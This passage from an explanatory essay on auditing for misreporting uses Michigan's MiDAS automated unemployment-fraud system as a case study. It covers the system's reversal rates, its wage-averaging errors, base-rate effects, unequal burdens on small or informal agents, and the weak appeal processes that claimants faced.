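The total loss is 32 in both cases, but a fine that costs someone her home probably does her more than ten times the harm of a fine a tenth the size. A firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers harsh penalties and few checks, whereas a government that counts it would check more often and punish less. In the case Ebrahimi and Franceschetti work out, the government should check more often when lying becomes more profitable, and keep the penalty the same.

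### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Das and colleagues suggest that agencies use AI to pick out a limited number of applicants for human auditors to check, instead of using it to refuse benefits. By contrast, from October 2013 to August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits, and in most cases the system also decided that they were guilty. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024), the state later acknowledged that it had imposed large fines automatically, without having a person double-check the computer's conclusions.

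The state afterwards reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

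That makes about 44,000 reversals in total, or 70% of the cases. Many accounts give an error rate of 93%, but that figure comes from the first batch of more than 20,000 computer-only cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000, but in early 2017 the agency was using that number for everyone whose case was under review, including people whose findings it later confirmed.

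A reversal doesn't always mean that the claimant's report was correct. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The agency was reviewing its own mistakes and may have had reasons to describe them this way. Even so, a false report, an overpayment and a deliberate lie are separate findings, and MiDAS treated them as one.

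Many other cases came from a crude calculation. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully reported no earnings for the next eight. The agency would credit her with $500 in every week, so she would appear to have hidden eight weeks of wages.

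The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the original finding relied on this averaging, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reversed its decision after contacting the claimant and learning something new, which it could have done before accusing them.

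Checking reports against a second source of information exposes misreporting in other cases, but it failed here because the agency assumed the second source was correct. When two records differ, finding out which one is wrong and why takes further work.

A class action accused the state of seizing people's pay and tax refunds without due process, and the state agreed to settle it for $20 million (State of Michigan, 2022). A judge gave final approval in early 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings stopped. The agency had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds.

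Even an accurate test can produce mostly wrong accusations when few people lie. Suppose the bank has a test that catches 90% of invented jobs and wrongly flags 5% of real ones. If 20% of its 400 reported jobs are false, the test flags 72 liars and 16 honest people, so 18% of its accusations are wrong. If only 2% are false, it flags about 7 liars and 20 honest people, so almost three quarters of its accusations are wrong. The bank can use an estimated misreporting rate to judge how far to trust a flag before anybody acts on it.

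### Who can answer a charge

In the audit models, an honest agent doesn't have to do anything to prove it. In practice, a salaried employee can send the bank a payslip within minutes, while a cleaner who works for cash may have nothing to send. If the bank treats missing paperwork as proof of a lie, people with informal jobs will receive most of the wrongful findings, even if the bank picks whom to check at random.

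Some organisations also lack the resources to respond to a claim of misreporting, and Zapzalka and colleagues warn that someone could use their estimator to target them. A national insurer can hire statisticians to challenge the assumption that an illness has the same effect on its patients as on other insurers' patients, but a small insurer may have to accept the estimate or pay the penalty.

Small agents are also more likely to be suspected by chance. Suppose every job reported in brokers' applications to a bank is real, and having a job raises the chance of repayment by 0.40. If each broker sends 1,000 applications, 400 of which report a job, and the bank has a clean dataset of the same size, about one honest broker in 30 would still get an estimated misreporting rate above 20%. With 100,000 applications in each dataset, almost none would. If the bank audited every broker whose estimate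 exceeded 20%, the honest brokers it audited would therefore mostly be small. It could audit fewer of them by acting only when the lower end of the confidence interval is well above zero, but it would then miss more small brokers who lie.

Zapzalka and colleagues recommend impact assessments alongside their method, to check whether using it burdens some organisations more than others. Chang and colleagues intend their ranking only as a guide to whom to monitor or audit. Neither paper explains how an accused organisation should see or contest the evidence, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti say their analysis leaves out appeals.

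Michigan's appeals were of little use to people who didn't know they needed one. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people couldn't appeal in time. An agreement in a separate lawsuit later required the state to tell claimants about an accusation and give them time to respond, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). Since August 2015, every finding of fraud has also had to be made by trained staff. That is an improvement, but the 44% reversal rate among cases with an investigator suggests that human review isn't enough if the reviewer relies on the same faulty figures.

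The claimant can often explain a discrepancy between reports. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin who worked part-time while claiming benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment for each week. The employer reported what she had earned each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. Martin took a year and a half to clear her name, and she didn't learn the details of the claim against her until the end.
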